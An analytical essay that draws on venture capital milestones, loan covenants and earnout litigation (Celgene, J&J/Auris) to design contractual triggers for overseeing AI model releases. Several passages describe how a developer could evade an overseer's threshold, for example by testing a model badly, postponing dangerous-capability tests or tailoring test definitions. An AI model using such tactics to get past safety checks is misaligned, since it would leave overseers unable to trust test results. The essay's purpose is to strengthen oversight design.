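An AI agreement could copy time vesting by making a developer's permission to offer a model expire after, say, six months unless a board renews it. The date is beyond dispute, and the board can consider evidence that test scores miss. But much then depends on who is on the board. Kaplan and Strömberg describe 17 companies, mostly research-heavy and without revenue, whose founders had much of their stake subject to time vesting and almost none of it tied to benchmarks. In 15 of them, neither the founders nor the investors controlled the board, and outside directors had the deciding votes. Kaplan and Strömberg think such directors were unlikely to remove a founder unless results were truly poor, so the founder could accept their judgment more safely than the investor's.

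### Who decides that a condition has been met

Investors wrote clauses about hiring and product features, mainly where they had control, even though economists often assume that contracts can't depend on unverifiable facts. Kaplan and Strömberg sorted 96 of the companies into five groups by their contract terms. In the group where investors had the most control, 5 of 14 companies had a clause about specific actions. In the two groups where founders were strongest, none of the 36 companies had a clause about actions or non-financial results, although 6 had one about financial results.

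These numbers are small, and Kaplan and Strömberg give two possible explanations. Investors may accept a vague condition only when they have enough power to decide whether the company has met it. Or the conditions may protect founders from investors who already have most of the power. If the first explanation is right, an investor could cheat by calling a success a failure, though investors known for doing this would presumably find it harder to attract good founders.

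Evidence from other countries also suggests that investors do much of the checking. Kaplan, Martel and Strömberg (2007), in *How do legal differences and experience affect financial contracts?*, studied 145 investments in 23 countries outside the United States. Contracts looked much the same in countries with strong and weak accounting standards, although they had expected weak standards to discourage clauses based on accounts. They point out that a venture investor can probably see how a company is doing at least as well as an outside auditor can, and may be able to enforce a condition without an auditor.

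Venture investors often sit on the board and read the company's internal figures, so they can work with loosely worded conditions. Overseers of AI usually see much less, so they would be better off with conditions that outsiders can check, or with a right of access that begins long before any threshold is near.

Investors abroad used fewer triggers overall. They set milestones for funding or shares in 39 percent of deals, compared with 53 percent in the American sample, and controlled the board in 12 percent, compared with 25 percent. Experienced investors used most American-style terms wherever they invested, so the local legal system mattered less than it first appeared to. Milestones were an exception, because experienced and inexperienced investors did not clearly differ in their use of them.

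These figures stop in 2001, and the American ones in 1999, so they are a poor guide to how often investors use milestones or contingent board seats today. A term's popularity also doesn't prove that it is a good one. *Venture Capital Contracts* (Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg, 2019) uses a large, newer set of first funding rounds to estimate how contract terms affect a start-up's success. It finds that investors use their bargaining power to get terms that are better for them than the terms that would maximize the start-up's value.

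### How the terms change later

In about 30 percent of later rounds in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, the parties changed terms from an earlier round. The most common change, in 11 of 34 cases, was to the price that triggers automatic conversion. The parties typically raised it, which let investors keep their special rights longer. In five cases, investors waived a funding milestone. The true numbers are probably higher, since many rounds were missing from the sample.

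Meeting a milestone entitles a company to the money. A company that misses one has to ask investors to waive it and may have to offer something in return, so the milestone can matter even if they agree.

*Changing the Nexus* (Bengtsson and Sensoy, 2009) compares consecutive financing rounds at 210 companies, mostly from 2006 and 2007. More than half of the new contracts repeated all six terms studied, even though the companies had often changed a great deal. Major renegotiation, in which earlier investors gave up shares or special rights, happened in 6 percent of cases. Minor changes to the old contract happened in about half, nearly always to match the new one. The study covers rights to money, not board seats or votes, so it provides little evidence about how often people renegotiate control.

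Investors' rights were least secure when companies struggled. Bengtsson and Sensoy (2015) report that after poor performance, existing investors tended either to let new investors be paid ahead of them or to give up their special rights altogether. A struggling company needs new money, and new investors can refuse to provide it until existing investors accept such concessions.

Founders also lose control to investors without any trigger, because they need money. Investors had a board majority in 12 percent of first rounds but 55 percent of fourth and later ones, largely because founders traded shares and board seats for more funding. A company that does badly gets worse terms in this trade. An AI overseer would have similar leverage if it supplied something the developer needed repeatedly, such as secure computing, because it could set new conditions each time.

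Founders can also have leverage when a company is sold. *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (Broughman and Fried, 2010) examines the terms of 50 sales of Silicon Valley companies in 2003 and 2004. In 31 of them, the contract entitled investors to the whole price, leaving founders and employees with nothing for their shares and little reason to support the sale. In 11 of the 50 sales, investors gave up part of what they were owed, on average $3.7 million, or about 11 percent.

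The expected concession was about $1.5 million larger when investors lacked a board majority and needed someone else's vote. It was also larger in companies incorporated in California, where the law gives ordinary shareholders more power to obstruct a sale. In a later article, *Carrots and Sticks*, Broughman and Fried find payments to the entrepreneurial team, including executives, in 45 percent of sales, averaging 9 percent of the deal's value.

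The investors' rights were clear and the sums were easy to calculate, but some investors still had to pay for cooperation. An AI overseer with a clear right to delay a release could be in the same position if it relied on the developer's staff to run the tests or switch the model off. It would be safer if the overseer could do both without their help.

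## Loan covenants

Banks tie some control over a company to its financial results in most of their corporate loans, whereas venture investors almost never let those results decide who controls the board. A financial covenant is a borrower's promise to keep some measure of its finances, such as the ratio of debt to earnings, on the right side of a threshold. If the borrower breaks the promise, the lender gains power over it. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) cites a finding that 96 percent of private credit agreements (loans from banks and similar lenders, not bonds) contain at least one financial covenant. American public companies have to disclose breaches, so researchers know much more about how often these triggers fire than about contingent board seats in start-ups.

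### How a covenant works

Suppose a loan limits a firm's debt to four times its yearly earnings. A firm that owes $380 million and earns $100 million has a ratio of 3.8, which is within the limit. If its earnings fall to $90 million, the ratio rises to 4.2 and the firm is in breach, even if it has never missed a payment. The firm calculates the ratio itself, usually every quarter, and sends it to the lender. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) explains that the firm must report a breach immediately.

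A breach counts as a default, so the lender may cancel any unused credit, demand immediate repayment of the whole loan and seize the collateral. Lenders rarely go that far. They usually look more closely at the firm and then grant a waiver, which excuses the breach for a fixed period, often in return for new terms.

Nini and colleagues give the example of Digital Generation Systems, which broke the limit on its leverage ratio at the end of September 2005. Its lenders granted a waiver on November 9. In exchange, they cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could spend on things like equipment. They also began checking that spending every quarter instead of every year. The right to recall the loan was useful to the lenders mainly as a threat. The company was not about to go bankrupt, and its cash flow was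 very strong the following year.

### What changes after a breach

Firms that breach covenants are usually doing badly and might have cut back anyway, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the breach. Chava and Roberts used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just on either side of a threshold. If a covenant requires a firm to be worth at least $1 billion, a firm worth $0.95 billion should be much like one worth $1.05 billion, except that its lender has gained power over it.

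They applied it to American loans made between 1994 and 2005 and found that after a breach, a firm's investment fell by about 1 percent of its capital per quarter, or 13 percent of what it had been investing. The fall was larger where lenders had more reason to worry about how managers would behave. It was 1.7 percent of capital for firms that had never dealt with the lender and 0.2 percent for firms with a long relationship.

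Later work casts doubt on whether the breaches caused this. Chava and Roberts estimated each firm's ratio from commercial databases, while *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) uses the ratios and thresholds that firms themselves disclosed. Investment was still lower after true breaches, but the difference disappeared among firms within 50 percent of the threshold. The sample contains only 158 true breaches, so it could easily miss a real effect. But firms in the sample also crowd just inside the threshold, so those on the two sides are probably not as similar as the method requires.

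Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) examined the filings of all American non-financial public companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10 and 20 percent reported a covenant breach each year. Breaches were followed by less investment, fewer acquisitions, less debt, smaller payments to shareholders and more changes of chief executive. In the earlier 2009 version of the paper, firms' assets grew by 10 percent in the year before a breach and shrank by 6 percent in the year after. The chance that a firm forced out its chief executive rose from about 1.5 percent per quarter before a breach to roughly 4 percent in the quarter after. Lenders don't vote on who runs a company, so they seem to have had influence beyond their contractual rights.

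Lenders probably caused at least some of these changes. The changes came right after the breach, while performance had typically been declining for more than a year before it, and they remained when Nini and colleagues controlled for the accounting figures that covenants use.

Economists disagree about who benefits. Nini and colleagues found that cash flow and share prices improved after a breach, and concluded that lenders' actions made the average firm more valuable. *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance* (Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva, 2022) compared firms in breach with firms that had run a similar risk but avoided it, and found that breaches were costly for shareholders, apparently because lenders used their control to make repayment more likely, as the cautious creditor in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory would.

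### The covenant as a diagnostic test

*Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) compares a loan covenant to a medical test. A positive result doesn't prove that the patient is ill, but it leads to a closer examination and, if necessary, treatment. Similarly, a breach gives the lender a chance to examine the borrower and decide whether to change the loan. A covenant can raise a false alarm, when a healthy firm breaches it, or miss a distressed firm that never breaches.

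Tightening the threshold trades misses for false alarms, and Griffin and colleagues show that the total expected cost of the two is lowest when

[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss] = f_D(t) / f_ND(t)

Here *p* is the share of borrowers in distress and *t* is the threshold. A higher reading means a firm looks worse, and the covenant fires when the reading is above *t*. f_D(t) is the probability density of distressed firms' readings at *t*, which measures how common readings near the threshold are among those firms. f_ND(t) is the same density for firms not in distress.

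The formula follows from the effect of tightening the threshold very slightly. The covenant then catches a few more distressed firms, in proportion to p × f_D(t), and each one saves the lender the cost of a miss. It also flags a few more healthy firms, in proportion to (1 − p) × f_ND(t), and each one adds the cost of a false alarm. The lender should keep tightening until the added costs equal the savings. That point is the best threshold, and rearranging the equality gives the formula.

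In an invented AI example, a test gives each new model a score. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless models and 2 for dangerous models, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. One model in twenty is dangerous, so *p* is 0.05 and (1 − p)/p is 19. With these distributions, the right-hand side of the formula is *e* raised to the power 2t − 2.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the left-hand side is 19/50, or 0.38, and the best threshold is 0.52. If a miss is 5 times as bad, the left-hand side is 3.8 and the best threshold is 1.67. The last column of the table shows the results for the ratio of 50 with a better test, on which dangerous models score 3 on average.

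| Out of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous | Miss costs 50 times as much | Miss costs 5 times as much | 50 times as much, better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.52 | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| Dangerous models caught | 47 | 32 | 48 |
| Dangerous models missed | 3 (7%) | 18 (37%) | 2 (3%) |
| False alarms | 288 | 45 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 86% | 59% | 70% |

In the first column, the overseer has chosen the best possible threshold for the test, but an alarm still raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to only 14 percent, so about six alarms in seven are false. If a trigger is sensitive enough to guard against catastrophe, most of its alarms will therefore be false.

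Repeated false alarms create pressure to waive the trigger. After a few years, the developer can point to a long list of models it held back for nothing, and the overseer may start to grant waivers out of habit or agree to a looser threshold. But if a miss really is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, moving the threshold from 0.52 to 1.67 would roughly double the total harm from errors, because the extra misses would outweigh the false alarms avoided. The overseer should have expected a long run of false alarms, so it doesn't show that the threshold is too tight.

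A better test helps, as the last column shows, although 70 percent of its alarms are still false. The other remedy is to make false alarms less disruptive. An alarm could lead to two weeks of closer testing, with a longer delay only if those results also look bad. The parties could then set a tight threshold without ignoring most of its alarms. Lenders and borrowers seem to reason this way. Dyreng, Ferracuti and Morris (2025), in *Renegotiation Costs and Debt Contract Design*, studied a tax change that made loans cheaper to renegotiate, and found that new contracts then had a higher initial likelihood of breach.

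The formula also shows that people who argue about a threshold may really disagree about *p*, the share of models that are dangerous. Suppose a developer accepts the test and the 50-to-1 cost ratio but thinks only one model in 200 is dangerous. Its best threshold is then 1.69, far above the overseer's 0.52. Lenders can estimate their equivalent of *p* from decades of bankruptcies. Nobody has a comparable record for dangerous AI models, so the two sides could argue about *p* for years without settling it, and they would do better to agree on the threshold directly.

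### How often covenants are wrong

Griffin and colleagues applied their model to the filings of 9,618 American public companies. The share that reported a breach each year fell by about 70 percent between 1997 and 2019. It peaked at 18 percent in the 2001 recession and was around 5 percent after 2012.

Researchers checked how each new breach ended at a subset of companies. They called a breach a true alarm if the lender raised the interest rate, cut the credit line, demanded early repayment, or made the firm sell assets or raise money. More than half of the breaches led to none of these. They counted a miss when a firm went bankrupt within a year without having reported a breach. By that measure, covenants missed about 30 percent of distressed firms.

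These rates depend on the lender's judgment, because a breach counts as a false alarm if the lender let it go. That judgment seems to have been reasonable on the whole, since firms that received a plain waiver had less debt and more cash than the others, and their cash flow was positive on average. An AI overseer's waivers would be harder to check. The overseer may learn that it wrongly waived an alarm only when somebody misuses the model, whereas a lender may discover its mistake in the next year's accounts.

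Among 403 bankruptcies, creditors recovered roughly 10 percentage points less of what they were owed when the firm had reported no covenant breach in the year before. The average recovery was about 54 percent. Some of this gap may come from firms that collapsed too quickly for a quarterly test to catch, and whose creditors would have lost more anyway. Still, the gap remained when Griffin and colleagues controlled for the firm's industry, the year and the share of its debt owed to banks.

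Fewer breaches by firms that were not in distress account for 61 percent of the drop in covenant breaches, and a lower rate of distress accounts for another 25 percent. Only 14 percent came from a decline in the share of distressed firms that breached a covenant. About three quarters of distressed firms did so until 2011, and the share then fell to around half.

Loan contracts became much looser between the late 1990s and 2016. The average number of financial covenants per loan fell from about 2.75 to just over 1.5, and the tightest covenant left the borrower about three times as much room before a breach. The covenants did get slightly better at distinguishing distressed firms from healthy ones, probably because lenders switched from balance-sheet measures to cash flow. On the scale of the AI example, the gap between the two groups' average scores grew from 2.2 to about 2.7.

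The bigger change was in how the parties weighed misses against false alarms. The estimates imply that they treated a miss as nearly six times as bad as a false alarm between 1997 and 2003, but less than twice as bad between 2012 and 2019. Griffin and colleagues attribute much of this change to larger borrowers and more scattered groups of lenders, for whom every renegotiation is a nuisance, and some of it to the easy credit of the 2010s, when investors may have worried less. An AI trigger could loosen in the same way during a long period without accidents, whether or not the danger had changed.

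After this decline, the rate jumped to nearly 20 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *CovenantAI* (Saunders, Steffen and Verhoff, 2025), which used a language model to classify filings up to 2022. *CovenantAI* uses a broader measure that includes cases in which the parties changed the loan in time to prevent a breach. Outright defaults with neither a waiver nor new terms within two quarters had fallen to about 1 percent by the end of the data.

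### Renegotiation

Lenders and borrowers often rewrite their contracts. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements made between 1996 and 2005. Over 90 percent of those meant to last more than a year had their amount, interest rate or length changed before the loan was due. Fewer than 18 percent of these changes were connected to a breach or a missed payment. Most happened because the borrower's prospects or the credit market had changed, and many gave the borrower more money or a lower rate.

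Roberts (2015), in *The role of dynamic renegotiation and asymmetric information in financial contracting*, tracked 501 loans to 114 firms over the life of each loan and found that the parties typically renegotiated every nine months. Over 75 percent of breaches led to a renegotiation, but actual or expected breaches accounted for less than 28 percent of renegotiations. In 46 percent of renegotiations, the parties changed only the covenants.

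Roberts and Sufi argue that triggers matter even if the parties later rewrite the contract, because a trigger mainly determines who has the stronger position when they negotiate. Their example is a pricing grid, a clause that automatically raises the interest rate when the borrower's cash flow falls. Without the clause, a borrower in trouble is better off under the old terms and has no reason to discuss new ones. With it, the borrower's margin over a benchmark interest rate may double, so the borrower has a strong reason to negotiate and the lender can ask for something in return. Roberts and Sufi found that loans with such a grid were more likely to end up with less credit and higher interest after cash flow fell.

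On this view, what happens if talks fail matters more than whether a trigger prescribes exactly the right response. If an AI developer may release its model without reaching an agreement with the overseer, the overseer has little to bargain with, however alarming the test result. If the release has to wait for an agreement, the developer will offer safeguards to get one.

*Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments* (Luneva, 2025) separates waivers from long-term amendments and finds that about 29 percent of loans had a covenant amended for the long term, usually within a year of signing. In 43 percent of these amendments, the borrower had not breached any covenant. The parties also tightened covenants more often than they loosened them, which would be surprising if amendments were mainly concessions to borrowers in trouble.

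Luneva's explanation is that the parties learn things after signing that no contract could have included, and that acting on them is cheap. In her model, an amendment costs an average firm about $4 million, while leaving control with the wrong party costs about $136 million. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the gap is wide enough to support scheduled reviews at which the parties could tighten or loosen an AI threshold. They should probably hold these reviews when no AI model is close to the threshold. A borrower needs its lender's consent to amend a covenant. If a developer can amend its safety policy without anyone's consent, the record of loans is no reason to expect it to tighten its thresholds as often.

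An outsider can also learn that something is wrong without a trigger. *Debt flexibility* (Bidder, Crouzet and colleagues, 2026) examined about 391,000 loans by large American banks. The banks changed the interest rate or end date on more than half of the loans they made jointly with other lenders, but on only 37 percent of those they made alone. Theories of renegotiation predict the reverse, since joint lenders have to agree on changes. Most of the changes to joint loans happened without a recorded breach, and changes were more likely after an audit or an update of the borrower's finances.

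Bidder and colleagues think the main reason is that monitoring a borrower costs about the same whatever the size of the loan, so it is worth doing only for large loans. Joint loans are much larger, and differences in size explain about half of the gap. An AI overseer that regularly inspects a developer could likewise raise a problem before any threshold is crossed, but someone must pay for the inspections even in years when nothing happens.

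### Staying just inside the threshold

A manager whose firm's financial ratio is about to cross a covenant threshold has a strong reason to adjust the ratio. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, looked for this in a large database of loans. If managers didn't interfere, about as many firms should fall just inside a threshold as just outside it. Dichev and Skinner found more firms just inside, clear evidence that firms avoid breaches.

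*Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* (Bordeman and Demerjian, 2022) extended the analysis to 2019 and confirmed the overall pattern, but found no bunching for the most common covenant, the ratio of debt to EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). This seems to have been a data problem, because *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* uses the ratios that firms reported and finds bunching for debt to EBITDA too. Across three common types of covenant, 30 percent of the observations fall in the band just inside the threshold and 0.6 percent in the band just outside it.

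Managers can move a ratio by changing the business as well as through accounting choices. Vishay Intertechnology, an electronic components manufacturer, told investors in its 2010 annual report that it could postpone investment and other optional spending to stay within its covenants. A lender might be quite happy with that. Similarly, an AI developer might stay below a threshold by removing dangerous material from a model's training data, which the overseer would welcome, or merely by testing the model badly. The score would look the same either way, so an overseer should look closely at any model that lands just below the threshold.

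The parties can also build leeway into the definitions. Chava and Roberts note that "debt" may mean total debt in one loan and only secured or long-term debt in another. Contracts commonly exclude noncash expenses, such as pay in shares, from the calculation of EBITDA, which makes earnings look higher. Many contracts count the unused part of a credit line as a current asset, even though the firm hasn't borrowed that money.

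A lender that agreed to a tailored definition knows what it means, and the tailored measure may track distress better than a standard one. But outsiders cannot check the trigger. When researchers calculate covenants from published accounts and standard definitions, about 96% of the breaches they find never happened. The public would likewise be unable to check an AI threshold that depends on a developer's own version of a test, even if the developer published its results on the standard version.

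### When lenders enforce

That measurement problem has distorted the evidence on how strict lenders are. Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2020), in *Lender Forbearance*, estimated that lenders enforce only 11 percent of breaches. They inferred breaches from databases and treated a breach as enforced if the company reported it in its filings. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* repeats the calculation after removing breaches that never took place, and the figure rises to about 94 percent. That figure is the share of real breaches that companies report, which doesn't show how often lenders punish them. Griffin and colleagues' finding that lenders let more than half go without serious consequences is a better guide to lenders' strictness, because they read what happened in each case.

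Bird and colleagues also found that lenders enforced more when credit was scarce, and less when many lenders had to vote for action or the borrower could easily get money elsewhere. These patterns are plausible, but they rest on the same faulty measure.

*Private Equity and Debt Contract Enforcement* (Haque and Kleymenova, 2023) uses better data, because American bank supervisors record whether a borrower is in breach and whether the lender has waived it. The paper compares ordinary firms with firms owned by private equity funds, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and so bring banks a steady flow of business. The funds' companies breached covenants somewhat more often, yet lenders cut their credit by only about 5 percent after a breach, compared with 11 to 12 percent for borrowers in general. Lenders were most lenient toward funds that had a long record of deals or had already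 borrowed a lot from them.

Private equity funds may also be better at rescuing companies in trouble, which would justify some leniency. Haque and Kleymenova found little difference between the two groups in how often loans eventually defaulted after a breach, so the leniency doesn't seem to have been a costly mistake. But it depended on the lender's commercial interests as well as the borrower's condition. A testing company that hopes for more work from an AI developer, or a government department that relies on the developer's models, would have similar reasons to be lenient.

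An enforcer's own troubles can also make it too harsh. Griffin and colleagues cite research on the 2008 financial crisis that found lenders in poor financial health were more likely than others to cut a firm's credit after a breach, even if the firm was sound. The breach gave them a chance to get their money back when they needed it. An AI overseer could similarly use a false alarm to get something unrelated to safety, such as cheaper access to the model. The agreement can make this harder by allowing the overseer to demand only further tests, safeguards and delay after an alarm.

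## Milestone payments in company sales

A start-up founder who must reach a milestone to get more funding runs the company and wants to reach it. After a company is sold, the party that runs it and the party that wants the milestone reached can be different. If the seller thinks its new drug will succeed and the buyer has doubts, they can agree on an earnout, in which the buyer pays part of the price at once and owes more if the drug meets a milestone by a certain date. The buyer then owns the company and directs the work that determines whether it must pay more.

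A contingent value right is a similar promise to the shareholders of a public company, usually one right per share. According to figures in Mondaq, 27 public deals included such rights in 2025, up from 7 in 2024. Earnouts are much more common. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) finds them in 24 percent of private company sales outside the life sciences in 2025, and in 78 percent of sales of biotechnology and drug companies.

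Milestone payment triggers require the buyer to pay but don't shift control. They matter for AI because a developer that schedules its own capability tests, like the buyer, controls the timetable and loses out if the threshold is crossed.

### How often buyers pay

SRS Acquiom represents sellers after a deal closes, so it sees which milestone payments buyers make. In a sample of 100 deals outside the life sciences that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, buyers had made some milestone payment in 59 percent of the deals but had paid only 21 percent of the maximum total. Where buyers paid anything, sellers typically received about half of the maximum.

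Companies miss drug milestones more often. Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* describes SRS Acquiom's study of 128 deals with 609 milestones due by mid-2025. The companies met 22 percent of the milestones and missed 73 percent, and 5 percent were pending. Buyers paid $6.5 billion, and sellers missed out on $27.4 billion. SRS Acquiom (2023) found disputes over earnouts in 28 percent of life sciences deals, and the parties had renegotiated 56 percent of those.

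These figures can't show how often buyers delay on purpose. Many experimental drugs fail no matter who owns them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a deadline was missed because the science failed or because the buyer stopped trying.

### The Celgene right

Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene, another drug company, in 2019 for $80.3 billion. Celgene's shareholders also received contingent value rights, which would each pay $9 (about $6.4 billion in total) if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three treatments by set deadlines.

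| Treatment | Deadline | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ozanimod, for multiple sclerosis | 31 December 2020 | March 2020 |
| Liso-cel (Breyanzi), for a blood cancer | 31 December 2020 | 5 February 2021 |
| Ide-cel, for another blood cancer | 31 March 2021 | 26 March 2021 |

Liso-cel missed its deadline by 36 days. BioWorld reported at the time that the miss automatically ended the whole agreement. The holders therefore got nothing, even though the other two treatments met their deadlines.

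A cliff like this makes a short delay valuable to the buyer. If the $9 had shrunk by 50 cents for every month or part of a month of delay, a 36-day delay would have saved Bristol about $700 million rather than $6.4 billion.

Holders alleged that Bristol deliberately slowed the approval. Their *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) accuses the company of filing a "materially deficient" manufacturing section in the liso-cel application after it took control of Celgene. At least part of the delay has an innocent explanation, since the pandemic held up an FDA inspection of a factory.

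No court has decided which account is right. An appeals court rejected the class action in May 2025 because the holders had not adequately alleged that Bristol intended to deceive them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal* (2025).

Much of the other litigation has been about who may sue. UMB Bank, the holders' trustee, sued in 2021. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because the investors who had appointed UMB owned their rights through intermediaries and were not the registered owners (Claims Journal, 2024). UMB appealed and filed a second suit, which the same judge let proceed in December 2025. In May 2026 he ruled in a separate case that an individual holder could not enforce the contract. The appeals court has vacated the dismissal of the first suit, according to the latest notice on UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights*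 page.

More than five years after the deadline, the holders are still waiting for a ruling on whether Bristol broke its promise. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it gave an overseer power without making clear who may enforce it, or who may replace an overseer that does nothing.

### The Auris robots

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a surgical robot maker, in April 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more. One of Auris's two robots, Monarch, guided a flexible scope into the lungs, and the other, iPlatform, was meant for abdominal surgery. J&J was already developing a rival to iPlatform called Verb, which was years behind schedule.

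The robots met none of the ten milestones. Fortis Advisors, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued in Delaware, where the trial court ruled in 2024 and the state Supreme Court ruled in 2026.

| Milestone | Payment | Deadline | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPlatform approved for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure | $400 million | End of 2021 | J&J liable in 2024, reversed in 2026 |
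| iPlatform approved for four groups of harder procedures | $150 million each | End of 2023 | J&J liable |
| Either robot approved for a procedure in the digestive tract | $150 million | End of 2023 | J&J liable |
| Monarch approved for urinary tract procedures | $100 million | End of 2020 | J&J not liable |
| Monarch approved for destroying soft tissue | $100 million | End of 2022 | J&J's efforts adequate, but liable for fraud |
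| Robot sales of $575 million | $500 million | End of 2022 | J&J not liable |
| Robot sales of $1.65 billion | $500 million | End of 2024 | J&J not liable |

The contract required J&J to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve the regulatory milestones. It defined such efforts as J&J's usual practice for a "priority medical device" with similar potential at a similar stage. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety and expected profit, but it could not base decisions on the cost of the milestone payments.

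The trial judge in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024) found that J&J broke this promise almost immediately. Within weeks of the purchase, J&J made iPlatform compete with Verb in seven surgical procedures. The current version of iPlatform was only months old, while Verb had been through years of revisions. Auris's engineers largely stopped their planned work to patch the robot so it could get through the competition.

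iPlatform won, and J&J then decided to combine it with Verb's parts and staff. An internal presentation from September 2019 put the launch of the combined robot in 2024, including a year's delay from merging the two. Every regulatory deadline for iPlatform fell before then. When J&J's chief executive asked why the robots were worth less together than separately, the head of the devices division replied that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment".

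J&J also pushed for the first approval to cover a complicated weight-loss operation, although simpler procedures would have met the first milestone. In April 2020, it wrote down the iPlatform and sales milestones to zero in its accounts, which produced a profit of $983.6 million. It introduced new staff bonuses with a target date for the first approval two years after the contract's deadline. By the end of 2021, it had shelved the robot.

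J&J didn't need to falsify any test results to do this, and it could give a business reason for each decision. One robot is cheaper to develop than two, and the complicated operation would sell more of its surgical instruments. A company that owed nothing to Auris's shareholders might reasonably have done the same. Delay is hard to police because a party that controls the work, and would lose if a threshold were crossed, can postpone the crossing through choices that look like ordinary management.

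### Damages and the appeal

Will awarded more than $1 billion, including interest. For the iPlatform milestones, the award weighted each payment by the chance of success the companies had estimated before the deal. J&J had estimated 85 percent for the first milestone and 75 percent for the others.

This method is fair to the buyer but may do little to deter it from breaking its promise. A buyer that makes a proper effort toward a $150 million milestone with a 75 percent chance of success expects to pay $112.5 million. A buyer that breaks its promise and loses in court pays the same amount, plus interest and legal fees. If sellers win only half of such cases, the buyer pays about $56 million on average, so breaking the promise can be cheaper.

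In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the judgment but reversed it on the first milestone. For that milestone, the contract required clearance through the FDA's 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to one already on the market. Four months after the purchase, the FDA said that new surgical robots could no longer use this route but could use another. At trial, Will had held that J&J should have used the other route, because the parties' real aim was approval and they had not foreseen the change. The Supreme Court held that they could have foreseen it, and that the contract left the risk with Auris's shareholders.

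The later milestones survived because iPlatform, once approved by the new route, could have served as the existing device in further 510(k) applications. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein) attributes about $300 million of the original award to the first milestone. The final judgment in January 2026 was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

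An AI trigger tied to one test has the same weakness as a milestone tied to one route to approval. The test may become too easy, or its makers may stop maintaining it. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) relays advice to plan for the possibility that a regulator will replace or remove the approval named in the contract. An AI agreement should similarly specify who chooses a replacement test and what happens until one is chosen.

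### Which protections worked

The comparison with J&J's other priority devices was Auris's most useful protection. J&J could identify only one comparable product, an orthopaedic robot called Velys. J&J had sought quick approval for a simple version of Velys, paid staff bonuses for getting it, and never forced Velys to merge with another project. J&J answered that it had spent over $2.25 billion on the Auris programme, far more than on Velys. But it spent a third of that after abandoning iPlatform, and $89 million on legal fees, including the cost of this lawsuit.

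The seller has to identify a basis for the comparison. Will cites an earlier case, Neurvana v. Balt, in which the contract measured the buyer against other companies in the industry. The court dismissed the claim because the seller had not identified any such companies.

Effort clauses allow some delays. J&J left Monarch's urinary tract project 15 percent understaffed while it concentrated on the lung version, but Will found no breach because the lung version had to get clearance first. The delay therefore helped reach the milestone, unlike the contest with Verb, which was for another product's benefit.

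Clauses about motive vary widely in strength. In another case brought by Fortis, against the device maker Medtronic, the contract prohibited only actions whose primary purpose was to frustrate the milestones. Medtronic won, and the court noted that the company had treated the product no differently from its other assets, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Earnouts*. The Auris contract was much stricter and barred J&J from even considering the cost of the payments, which Will found it had done. Fortis still won nothing for the sales milestones under this clause. They had no effort clause, so Fortis had only the motive clause to rely on, and it could not show that the breach had caused the missed sales.

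J&J also had to report its progress every quarter. Will found these reports adequate, so a buyer can apparently meet a reporting duty while breaking the promise it is reporting on. The damaging evidence came from internal messages and presentations that J&J had to hand over for the trial. Even that evidence was incomplete, because the chief executive's phone had automatically deleted his text messages and records of hundreds of laboratory sessions were missing. An AI overseer would need the right to see the developer's test records and planning documents as they are written, and the developer would have to be required to keep them.

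J&J also misled Auris's shareholders before they signed. Its chief executive described the soft tissue milestone as so certain that the payment was effectively upfront. He didn't mention that a patient had died in a study of the device the milestone depended on, or that the FDA was investigating. Before agreeing to a threshold, an AI overseer should ask for every relevant test result the developer already has.

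Another possible remedy is to make the full payment due if the buyer sells or abandons the product. Neither dispute tested such a clause. Fortis argued that J&J had repudiated the contract when it wrote the milestones down to zero, but Will disagreed because the write-down was only an accounting measure and J&J was still putting some resources into the robots. A clause tied to abandonment would have spared Fortis from proving that iPlatform would otherwise have succeeded. But it would give the buyer a reason to keep a token team on a dead project, so it should define abandonment as something like falling below a minimum level of staff or spending.

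### When the developer schedules the test

An AI developer can delay in many of the ways J&J did. It can assign its best testers to another project, wait for a better version of the test, or decide that a model is too unfinished to be worth testing. These delays let a developer that is reluctant to declare a threshold crossed avoid having to dispute a test result.

The comparison with the buyer's own practice also works well for AI developers. They work hard to get the best possible scores on the coding and mathematics tests they advertise. An agreement could require them to put the same staff, computing power and time into tests for dangerous capabilities, and an auditor could compare the two efforts.

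However, J&J had to hold back the robot itself to avoid the payments, which meant giving up the chance of earlier sales. An AI developer can postpone the test without postponing the capability, so it loses much less by delaying.

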